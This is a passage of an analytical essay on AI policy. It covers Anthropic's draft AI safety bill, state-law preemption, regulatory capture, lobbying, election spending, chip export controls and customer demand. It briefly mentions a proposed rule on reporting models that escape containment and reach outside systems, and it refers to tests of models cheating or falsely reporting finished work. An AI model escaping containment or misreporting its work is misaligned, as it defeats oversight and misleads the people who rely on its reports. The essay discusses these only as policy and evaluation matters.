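Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI viewed the draft more favorably. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him calling it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and more than other frontier labs had offered. The draft gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did. But without licensing, Bullock expected auditors to compete for the labs' business by offering the easiest inspection at the lowest price.

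He also suggested an innocent reason for the weak enforcement. A hostile president could most easily abuse such a law's emergency powers and broad rulemaking, and the government had already excluded Anthropic from defence work and used export controls to force two of its models offline. Fear of abuse is a good reason to involve a judge. But letting evaluators certify themselves and preventing state courts from suspending a model look more like a company protecting its business, because fear of abuse does not explain either choice.

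### Anthropic's answer and the retreat on preemption

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him calling the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promising to rewrite it. He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down its models. He defended some preemption, saying certain members of Congress would not vote for a bill that put no limit on regulation.

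Cimino said the damage threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He also pointed to two changes made after the summer's incidents. One would let a court halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model, and the other would require a lab to report a model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems. The reporting requirement would presumably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, even though that attack caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

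His defence of the court procedure was less successful. He compared it to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers, but Mowshowitz replied that workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz would have the government suspend a dangerous model immediately and let the company challenge the decision quickly in court. This would also protect against abuse, though a company could lose weeks of sales before a judge lifted a mistaken or malicious order.

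By the end of November, Amodei had taken a stronger position than Anthropic did in June, when the company would have accepted some preemption in exchange for a strict federal law. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he wrote that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes.

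Congress was already moving in the same direction. On 19 November, 11 days before the essay, Trahan released a summary of changes to the FRONTIER Act that would keep it from overriding more protective state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text was still unavailable ten days later. On this question, Anthropic seems to have followed its critics and the politicians.

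### The federal bills in December 2026

Much of the change is due to the elections. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so supporters of regulation have less need to trade away state laws for Republican votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects many members to want heavy regulation but points out that Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a bill would need either his signature or many Republican votes.

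The FRONTIER Act is the leading House bill, but its drafters have not settled how long or how far it should override state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, complained about its three-year preemption provision, telling a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed a framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that any such framework should override state laws because differing rules are costly and confusing.

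The administration has also tried to limit state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules already displace conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to displace state laws.

### Two theories of regulatory capture

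Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated company shapes rules for its own advantage. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, if the rule raises its rivals' costs enough. Suppose a company sells a product for $10 that costs $6 to make. A new rule adds $1 per unit to its costs and $3 per unit to its rivals' costs, and the market price rises to $12. The company's profit on each sale increases from $4 to $5. It gains overall if the price rises by more than its own costs do and it doesn't lose too many customers.

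Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in the same year why such rules win support. He used the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down their legal competition for a day. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons while pleasing the bootleggers.

Anthropic could be both Baptist and bootlegger. Its leaders may sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer the version of a rule that helps their company, so proving they are sincere would not refute the charge. The details of the rules are better evidence. Bootleggers would want to stop legal alcohol sales on Sundays, but not to improve the policing of illegal sales. A company trying to capture its regulator should likewise favour provisions that burden its competitors and resist those that constrain itself.

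David Sacks's attack on Anthropic in October 2025 is the best-known version of the charge. He accused the company of fearmongering and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he thought was hurting start-ups. A year later he attributed calls for a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the largest AI companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. Terry complained in the National Review that Amodei wanted the government to impose "his own proposed regulations" on every frontier company.

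### Who would bear the costs

Anthropic's thresholds make the charge about start-ups hard to sustain. Many companies could afford to train a model with 10^25 operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours, which would cost roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. But the June framework covers only companies that also have $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, which excludes almost all start-ups.

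Companies just above the line have more reason to complain. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $600 million in revenue pays 3.3% of it, while one with $30 billion pays less than 0.1%. Anthropic also suggested that a threshold based on what models can do might eventually make more sense than one based on training costs. Depending on its design, such a threshold could reach small developers that build dangerous models cheaply. Safety would be a good reason to include them, but they would find the rules much harder to afford than Anthropic would.

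Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, could face a larger burden. They cannot recall copies that other people already have, so an order to restrict a released model might be impossible to obey. In practice, they would need to satisfy evaluators before release. This would benefit Anthropic, which sells access to models it keeps under its own control and would lose customers to good free alternatives. It is also a reasonable precaution for dangerous models that cannot be recalled, so both the bootleggers and the Baptists in Yandle's account would have reason to support it.

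The likely effects of the main proposals on companies above the thresholds are as follows.

| Proposal | Effect on Anthropic | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks and risk reports | Small, since it already publishes them | Larger for developers that publish less |
| Embedded evaluators | Small, since METR already has such access | OpenAI would have to widen the access it gives |
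| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Large, since its own rule is 14 days | Large for other leaders; later for trailing labs |
| Government power to block a model | Large, since its models are among the most capable | Large for other leaders and hardest for open-weight developers |
| No protection from lawsuits | It stays liable for careless harm | The same |

The first two rows fit Salop and Scheffman's theory, because Anthropic would spend less than its rivals to comply with rules that match its existing practice. But the companies that would have to change most are mainly large ones. Google, Meta and OpenAI can easily afford evaluators, and the expense would be far too small to raise the price of AI much.

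The waiting period doesn't fit the theory well, because a lab whose only aim was to preserve its lead would have little reason to propose it. Suppose the period is 75 days and applies once a model reaches a certain level of ability. If Anthropic reaches that level 90 days before a rival, its lead shrinks to 15 days while it waits. The rival then has to wait too, which restores the lead. But a foreign developer outside the law would not have to wait, so Anthropic would permanently lose most of its lead over that company.

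Liability is another point in Anthropic's favour. Companies that write their own regulations often want protection from lawsuits in return for compliance, and Anthropic rejected such protection in June and November. Cimino said the October draft preserved liability under state common law.

The draft's enforcement provisions are the most damaging evidence against the company. They would have made its models harder to block, let it hire evaluators that no agency had approved, and prevented states from going further. Every other large lab would have benefited in the same way. The provisions therefore suggest capture through rules too weak to constrain the leading companies, which is almost the reverse of Sacks's charge that heavy rules would crush small ones.

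## Lobbying, election spending and chip export controls

A lab at the frontier earns more money and can spend some of it on politics. It can hire lobbyists to explain its proposals to officials, employ former government policymakers, and help friendly candidates win elections. It hopes to gain access, so that officials hear its side before they decide. Anthropic has done all three. But none of them requires a frontier model, so a rival lab, a chipmaker or an investor who has never trained a model can buy the same things.

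### What the companies spend on lobbying

Anthropic spent $720,000 on federal lobbying in 2024, according to Tech Edition (2025). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026. The table compares Anthropic's spending with that of four other companies, in millions of dollars.

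| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.2 | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 14.9 | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Most of the other figures come from Issue One, a bipartisan group that campaigns for political reform. It published the 2025 totals in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and the 2026 totals in *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence* (2026) and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Meta's 2024 total comes from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025), and Alphabet's 2024 total is calculated from its growth in 2025.

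From July to September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. Comparisons with Nvidia are only approximate because it reports its spending under a definition from tax law, while the two labs use the one in the lobbying law, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

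These sums are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so it spent about 2 cents on lobbying for every $100 it earned. A lab with a twentieth of that revenue could have matched this spending with 43 cents of every $100. Almost any serious AI company could therefore afford a lobbying operation of this kind without frontier revenue.

Companies sometimes hire the same lobbyists. Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, including 111 paid for by Alphabet. Of the 324, 31 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

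Former officials are harder to share, and the access they bring can disappear after an election. By May 2025 Anthropic had hired Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra from the Biden administration, and another Biden official, Ben Buchanan, was advising it. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that Trump's officials complained about these hires at a White House meeting. Anthropic also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans, but this apparently did not reassure Trump's officials. Meanwhile, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen have seats on the White House's AI advisory council.

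Companies can also lobby more in response to trouble. At the end of Anthropic's record second quarter, the Commerce Department forced two of its models offline and the company rushed to negotiate. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that AI companies were spending more to hold off tougher regulation and shape the rules on testing models. Lobbying would therefore be correlated with government attention even if it achieved nothing.

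### Two networks in the 2026 elections

Anthropic has spent far more on elections than on lobbying. The money goes mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates' campaigns. In late 2025 two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that its main fundraising group, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's share, about $40 million, is 11 times what the company spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026.

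Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, advocates a single, light federal framework instead of separate state laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the group raised $125 million in its first months. Its largest named donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The group has one super PAC for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit that can run issue ads without naming its donors.

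The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |
| Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

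The two networks clashed in several primaries, the most expensive of which was in Manhattan in June. Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in a crowded field for the Democratic nomination there. Weigel (2025) observed in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that being the industry's first target helped him at the start, because it gave a little-known candidate an enemy to campaign against. He lost, although his supporters at Public First spent almost twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future.

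His defeat also cost the winners future donations. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Pressure from a lab's own staff is similar to the pressure Amodei describes in his story about recruits, but here it restrained an executive's political spending without a rival lab setting an example.

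### Why a winning record can mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, and Public First's won 10 of 17. A network can get a record like Leading the Future's without changing any result if it mostly backs likely winners. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of the 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help and the other eight each had a 40% chance. It could expect 38 wins from the first group and about three from the second, or 41 in total. Leading the Future did favour safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing Wired, reports that it put most of its money behind expected winners and lost most of its competitive races. The network's Republican arm and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost a seat that Republicans usually hold easily.

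The primaries are better evidence of influence. In a district that one party always wins, the winner of that party's primary goes to Congress, and voters may know little about the candidates. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future concentrated on primaries because it thought money was more effective there at making candidates known and shaping their views on AI. But it often chose front-runners in primaries as well. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* described two of its Senate picks, Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, as favourites who already had Trump's endorsement.

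Helping a candidate win does not determine how they will vote, either. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, noted that an early advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, called him a "Trump conservative" and never mentioned AI directly. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. It also backed Jay Obernolte, whose FRONTIER Act would regulate the leading labs. That support may have made him more willing to listen to the group, but he was already one of the main House members writing AI legislation.

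Some of the winning candidates Public First backed have clearer records, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law. Its money may not have decided those races, since Wiener was already a prominent state senator and Democrats did very well everywhere. Public First also backed several Republicans who lost. Ten members are under 2% of Congress, though one or two experts can have unusual influence over a technical bill.

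Voters' opinions probably mattered more than either network. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of respondents said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats won in Texas and Ohio partly by campaigning against data centres, and that both AI networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in general elections. The two networks' roughly $117 million was also much less than the $445 million Elon Musk spent.

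Anthropic's donation helped give advocates of regulation as much money as their opponents, who would otherwise have heavily outspent them. This is a benefit of having revenue, but it is weaker support for building frontier models, because Andreessen and Horowitz paid for the other side without building any. Matching the other side's spending also doesn't give Public First the same power, since it needs majorities in both chambers, and usually 60 votes in the Senate, to pass a bill.

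### Anthropic's campaign on chip exports

Chip exports to China are a harder test, because Anthropic's position has set it against its own suppliers and, for most of the period, against the administration. Training and running frontier models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, and Nvidia sells the most important ones. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China. Anthropic wants tighter limits so that Chinese developers fall further behind. Its main requests and interventions since early 2025 are:

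- In January 2025, Amodei argued in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the government should keep the restrictions and enforce them well.
- In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and to seek agreements with other countries against smuggling.
- In April 2025, it asked the administration to keep, with changes, a Biden-era rule that capped chip sales to most countries, and to spend more on enforcement.
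- In January 2026, Amodei attacked the approval of sales of a much better chip, the H200, and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
- From July to September 2026, its lobbyists worked on the export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, a bill to give Congress more say over chip sales.

The government's decisions followed a very uneven course.

| Date | Decision | Effect on Anthropic's position |
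|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Commerce requires licences to sell the H20 to China | In favour |
| May 2025 | The administration withdraws the Biden-era caps | Against |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again | Against |
| December 2025 | Congress leaves the Gain AI Act out of its annual defence bill | Against |
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government | Against |
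| November 2026 | Commerce limits Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad | In favour |
| December 2026 | Leaders in Congress agree to put three chip bills in the defence bill | In favour, if the bill passes |

The Gain AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill* describes a fight over the bill between Nvidia and an alliance of China hawks and AI safety advocates. Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill because it would have protected their own chip supply. The White House lobbied against it.

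The November 2026 rule addresses a gap in the export limits, under which a Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one in a foreign data centre. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for certain shipments to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator may also need a licence before it starts using covered chips it already owns to supply such computing power.

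*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) describes the three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking machines, although negotiators softened it so that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML could still service some restricted machines with American permission. The whole defence bill still has to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

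### Nvidia's answer and Anthropic's interest

Nvidia's best argument is that shutting it out of China gives Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, a protected home market. Huawei could use the revenue to expand production and improve its chips. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* mostly sides with supporters of export controls, but concedes that they have yet to answer this argument.

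Much depends on how soon the extra computing power would matter. Suppose China could buy a million American chips a year, while Huawei makes the equivalent of 300,000. If Huawei's output grew by 50% a year with American competition and doubled each year without it, China's annual supply would be as follows.

| Year | With American sales | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 million | 0.30 million |
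| 2 | 1.45 million | 0.60 million |
| 3 | 1.68 million | 1.20 million |
| 4 | 2.01 million | 2.40 million |

With these invented figures, a ban reduces China's chip supply for three years and increases it afterwards. Someone who expects the most important advances within three years, as Amodei broadly does, should therefore favour the ban, while someone who expects a long contest might side with Nvidia. Limits on chipmaking machines would weaken Nvidia's argument, because guaranteed customers help Huawei little if it cannot expand production.

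Export limits would also help Anthropic's business. Chinese developers offer cheap models that compete with Claude, and many let anyone download them. Fewer chips for China could mean more for American buyers, which is why Microsoft and Amazon favored the Gain AI Act. Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies in 2025, which Amodei says cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. Giving up that revenue looks like evidence of sincerity, but it also leaves the company with few sales in China to lose if relations worsen.

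So the charge of self-interest is fair, though it doesn't settle whether the policy is good. Anthropic also took some risks that a purely commercial lobbyist would probably have avoided. It opposed an administration that could punish it, and it criticized Nvidia, which had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon supported the Gain AI Act without making comparisons to North Korea, as Anthropic had.

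### What the results followed

Anthropic's results on chip controls do not match its position at the frontier. Its models were among the best in the world throughout 2025, yet it lost almost every decision on chip exports that year. Its one success, the licence requirement for the H20, lasted about three months, and lawmakers in both parties had also asked for it. Mythos may later have helped by showing officials what a Chinese developer could build with enough chips, but two months after announcing Mythos, Anthropic was itself the target of export controls.

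Lobbying budgets do not explain the results either. Microsoft spent $10.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives Amazon's total as $17.9 million. Nvidia spent about $5 million and beat them both on the Gain AI Act. All three companies lobbied on many other subjects, so the totals don't measure effort on this bill. But Trump liked Nvidia's chief executive and the White House already wanted to sell chips abroad, which was more useful to Nvidia than a larger budget. A year later, Nvidia lost ground despite setting a lobbying record.

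In between, Nvidia's reputation and the balance of power in Congress had changed. In November 2026 Huang admitted an affair with a business partner whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence source. Her Singapore company was under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang said he never believed she was a spy and that Nvidia had obeyed the law, but on 1 December he acknowledged under oath that some chips had ended up in China. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* attributes the renewed push to the scandal and to the Democrats' victory, which they won partly by opposing the AI industry.

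Like the accident in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the scandal made new limits likely with or without Anthropic's influence, so their progress is weak evidence of that influence. Limits also had broad support in Congress long before the scandal, though not from the White House. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the committee approved the AI Overwatch Act 42 to 2 in January, over the objections of David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser.

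The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the administration had still not endorsed the three bills, but had added the provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act. Trump had also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the bill's firmest ban covers chips he already opposed selling. That ban does not cover the H200, whose sale Amodei had attacked. The version introduced in the House would let Congress block individual licences, but only through a joint resolution, which the president could veto.

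Agreement between Anthropic and officials therefore fits the record best, with the scandal explaining the timing. Anthropic may have kept chip export controls under discussion during 2025, when few other AI developers wanted to argue with Nvidia. The limit on renting chips abroad is not clear evidence of Anthropic's influence, because the White House put the limit in the bill and Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican, backed it.

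## Whether customers and investors reward caution

A lab can stay at the frontier only while customers buy its models and investors fund the next ones. The race-to-the-top argument therefore works only if a lab can be cautious without losing too many of either, and it is much stronger if caution also attracts customers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei believes caution does attract them. He told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand.

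Customers might behave in any of three ways:

- They prefer safer models, and will pay more or accept less ability to get one.
- They choose on ability, and favour a cautious company when two models are about equally good.
- They do not care about safety.

The second possibility would support Anthropic's case for building frontier models, because a company would gain nothing from caution until its model was good enough to compete.

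Whether customers reward caution also depends on who benefits from it. A bank may pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its records or falsely report that a job is finished, but it gets no noticeable benefit from a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon. Markets tend to provide too little protection for people other than the customer, which is the kind that matters most for preventing a catastrophe.

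### The rush to Claude after the Pentagon dispute

Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps on Saturday 28 February 2026, the day after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed and OpenAI signed its own agreement. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude's free active users had grown by over 60% since the start of the year and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled. Some people posted guides to deleting ChatGPT accounts. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% that Saturday. Knop, in *After dispute with Pentagon*, cites estimates that people uninstalled ChatGPT 295% more often than usual.

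But Claude had been climbing for weeks. It ranked around 42nd in early February, when Anthropic mocked OpenAI in a Super Bowl advert (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude is suddenly the most popular iPhone app following Pentagon feud*). An Anthropic spokesperson told EMARKETER that Claude had stayed in the top ten nearly every day since 8 February (*Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*). Anthropic also made switching easier that weekend with a tool for importing a user's history from other chatbots.

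The analytics firm Apptopia, in *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), credited Claude's success largely to product improvements and app advertising, noting that Claude's churn, the rate at which users leave, had fallen from 55% in August to 36% in February. But Apptopia wrote this before the largest jump. A month later, it found that Claude's share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps had risen from about 4% in February to 10% in March. Improvements to Claude also make a poor explanation for the bad reviews and uninstalls, since they would give nobody a reason to punish ChatGPT on that particular day. The dispute probably won Anthropic many users, on top of growth that was already under way.

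People kept using the app after the excitement faded. Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO* reports that monthly US downloads rose from nearly 670,000 in January to 7.42 million in March, then fell to 3.26 million in September. Over the same months, Claude's share of daily users kept rising, to 14.9%. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that the share of new users who still visited Claude's website after six months rose from 25% to 45%.

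OpenAI's losses are less clear. ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, according to AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites* (2026). Yet ChatGPT's downloads rose 8% in March. Its share of daily users fell by about 3 percentage points that month, but it had already been losing an average of 2.5 points a month since August, mostly to Google's Gemini.

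These users were supporting a company that had refused to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, not choosing a safer model, and some may have just disliked the president who attacked it. Their support was also a small part of Anthropic's business. According to 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026), a Chinese report of estimates by the firm AppMagic, people spent $97.2 million on Claude through mobile apps in July, up from $7.5 million in January. Three months at that rate would be under 2% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Web subscriptions would raise the consumer share, but the company still depends mainly on businesses and developers.

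### The business customers who hesitated

Many businesses reacted to the dispute in the opposite way from consumers. Anthropic's lawyer told a court in March that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing to work with it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic tells judge billions of dollars at stake if US shuns AI tool* (2026). A pharmaceutical company asked to shorten its contract by ten months. A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract and blamed Anthropic's trouble with the government.

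Business Standard's *Anthropic says Pentagon blacklisting could hit sales, harm reputation* (2026) lists larger sums from executives' court statements. The executives expected Anthropic to immediately lose over $150 million in annual defence revenue, and to lose over $100 million in future sales after a partner moved a Food and Drug Administration project to a rival model. Talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million had run into trouble, and another customer had paused a $15 million contract.

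Together with the halved contract, these come to about $450 million, or roughly 1.4% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. That total mixes yearly revenue, whole contracts and deals that Anthropic may have saved. The executives' forecast of "multiple billions" in losses covered the whole business and allowed for how likely each customer was to read the government's orders as broadly as possible. A judge suspended most of those orders within three weeks of the lawsuit, so nobody can tell whether the forecast was realistic.

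Other customers do not seem to have followed the nervous ones in pulling back. Big Technology reports that visits through company login systems, a rough measure of business use, grew about fourfold between March and the autumn. But the court statements are the only evidence here of businesses changing a purchase because of Anthropic's principles, and all of those businesses bought less. They were probably worried about the government's reaction rather than the principles themselves.

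### Revenue and market share

Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly in a year when it also made several expensive decisions for safety. The table uses figures from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times. The figures for the first two quarters are calculated from the half-year totals and the reported growth rate.

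| Period | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion | – | Loss of about $8 billion |
| January to March 2026 | About $4.7 billion | – | Loss of about $1.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | About $11.5 billion | About 140% | Profit of $974 million |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | Loss of $567 million |

OpenAI does not publish comparable accounts. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in October that its annualized revenue, the latest rate of sales extended over a year, had reached $50 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized, was $68 billion. But the companies count sales through partners, such as cloud providers, differently. Axios reported in October that an earlier figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had included those sales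 in full, as Anthropic's figures do. By that method, the two companies were about level.

So Anthropic's caution has not stopped it from matching its main rival. This shows that a company can be cautious and still compete, at least if it has excellent models, but it doesn't show that caution helped.

Anthropic's estimated share of business spending on language models grew for several years before the Pentagon dispute. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) puts it at 12% in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27%. Anthropic already had a reputation for safety in 2023, when its share was small. Over the next two years its models improved much more than its reputation did, which suggests that businesses were responding mainly to the models.

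The slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 supports the same conclusion. In thezvi, Mowshowitz attributes it largely to a period when users disliked several Claude models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions concerns about how Claude Fable stores data, and a possible seasonal dip. If customers were loyal to Anthropic for its caution, a few disappointing releases should have mattered less to them.

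### How much coding explains

Claude's greatest commercial strength is writing software. The Paypers and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) both credit Anthropic's growth particularly to its coding tool, Claude Code.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Only 7% used Claude as their main assistant, but 33% named it as their first choice for coding, close behind ChatGPT's 39%. Users were significantly more likely to choose Claude for coding than for companionship. If a reputation for caution were attracting them, they should favour Claude for private matters such as companionship, where trust matters most.

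Zou also asked which companies people trusted. Among users who ranked both, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT and 66% put it above Gemini. Of Claude's users, 76% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, but only 41% of people who knew of it without using it did the same. The equivalent figures among non-users were 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini.

Zou concludes that users come to trust Claude through experience. Some of the gap in trust between users and non-users may instead arise because people who already trust a company are more likely to try its product. Either way, four months after a dispute that drew wide press coverage to Anthropic's principles, people who had not used Claude still trusted it less than they trusted its rivals. This casts some doubt on the idea that caution attracts new customers, though it may help to keep existing ones.

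The survey does show people willing to pay to protect their own privacy. When offered hypothetical subscription plans, they valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month. Zou did not ask what they would pay to prevent a model from harming other people.

Coding ability and safety also overlap. A programmer who leaves a model working alone for hours needs it to follow instructions and report honestly on what it did. The tests of cheating described earlier measure this, and Claude did much better in them than Grok or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of what customers call quality may therefore come from safety work. But OpenAI's model cheated even less, so such behavior cannot be the only reason customers choose Claude.

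### Whether customers leave for cheaper models

Customers who value caution should be willing to pay more for it, so prices offer another test. *State of AI* (2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and people used Claude heavily despite its high price. The study attributes this to a preference for quality and reliability. Because it compares different models, it can't show how many customers Claude would lose by raising its price.

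Later figures from the same marketplace are less encouraging. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that in mid-2025, closed models, which only their developers control, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories handled 23%, though their total use had grown. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, a company with no published safety framework.

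Traffic figures overstate how much revenue the American laboratories have lost. In 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), and open models cost $0.23. If those prices still held and open models had the other 77% of traffic, the American laboratories would receive about 70% of the money. OpenRouter's users also switch providers more readily than large companies do. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* found that only 11% of business teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing provider.

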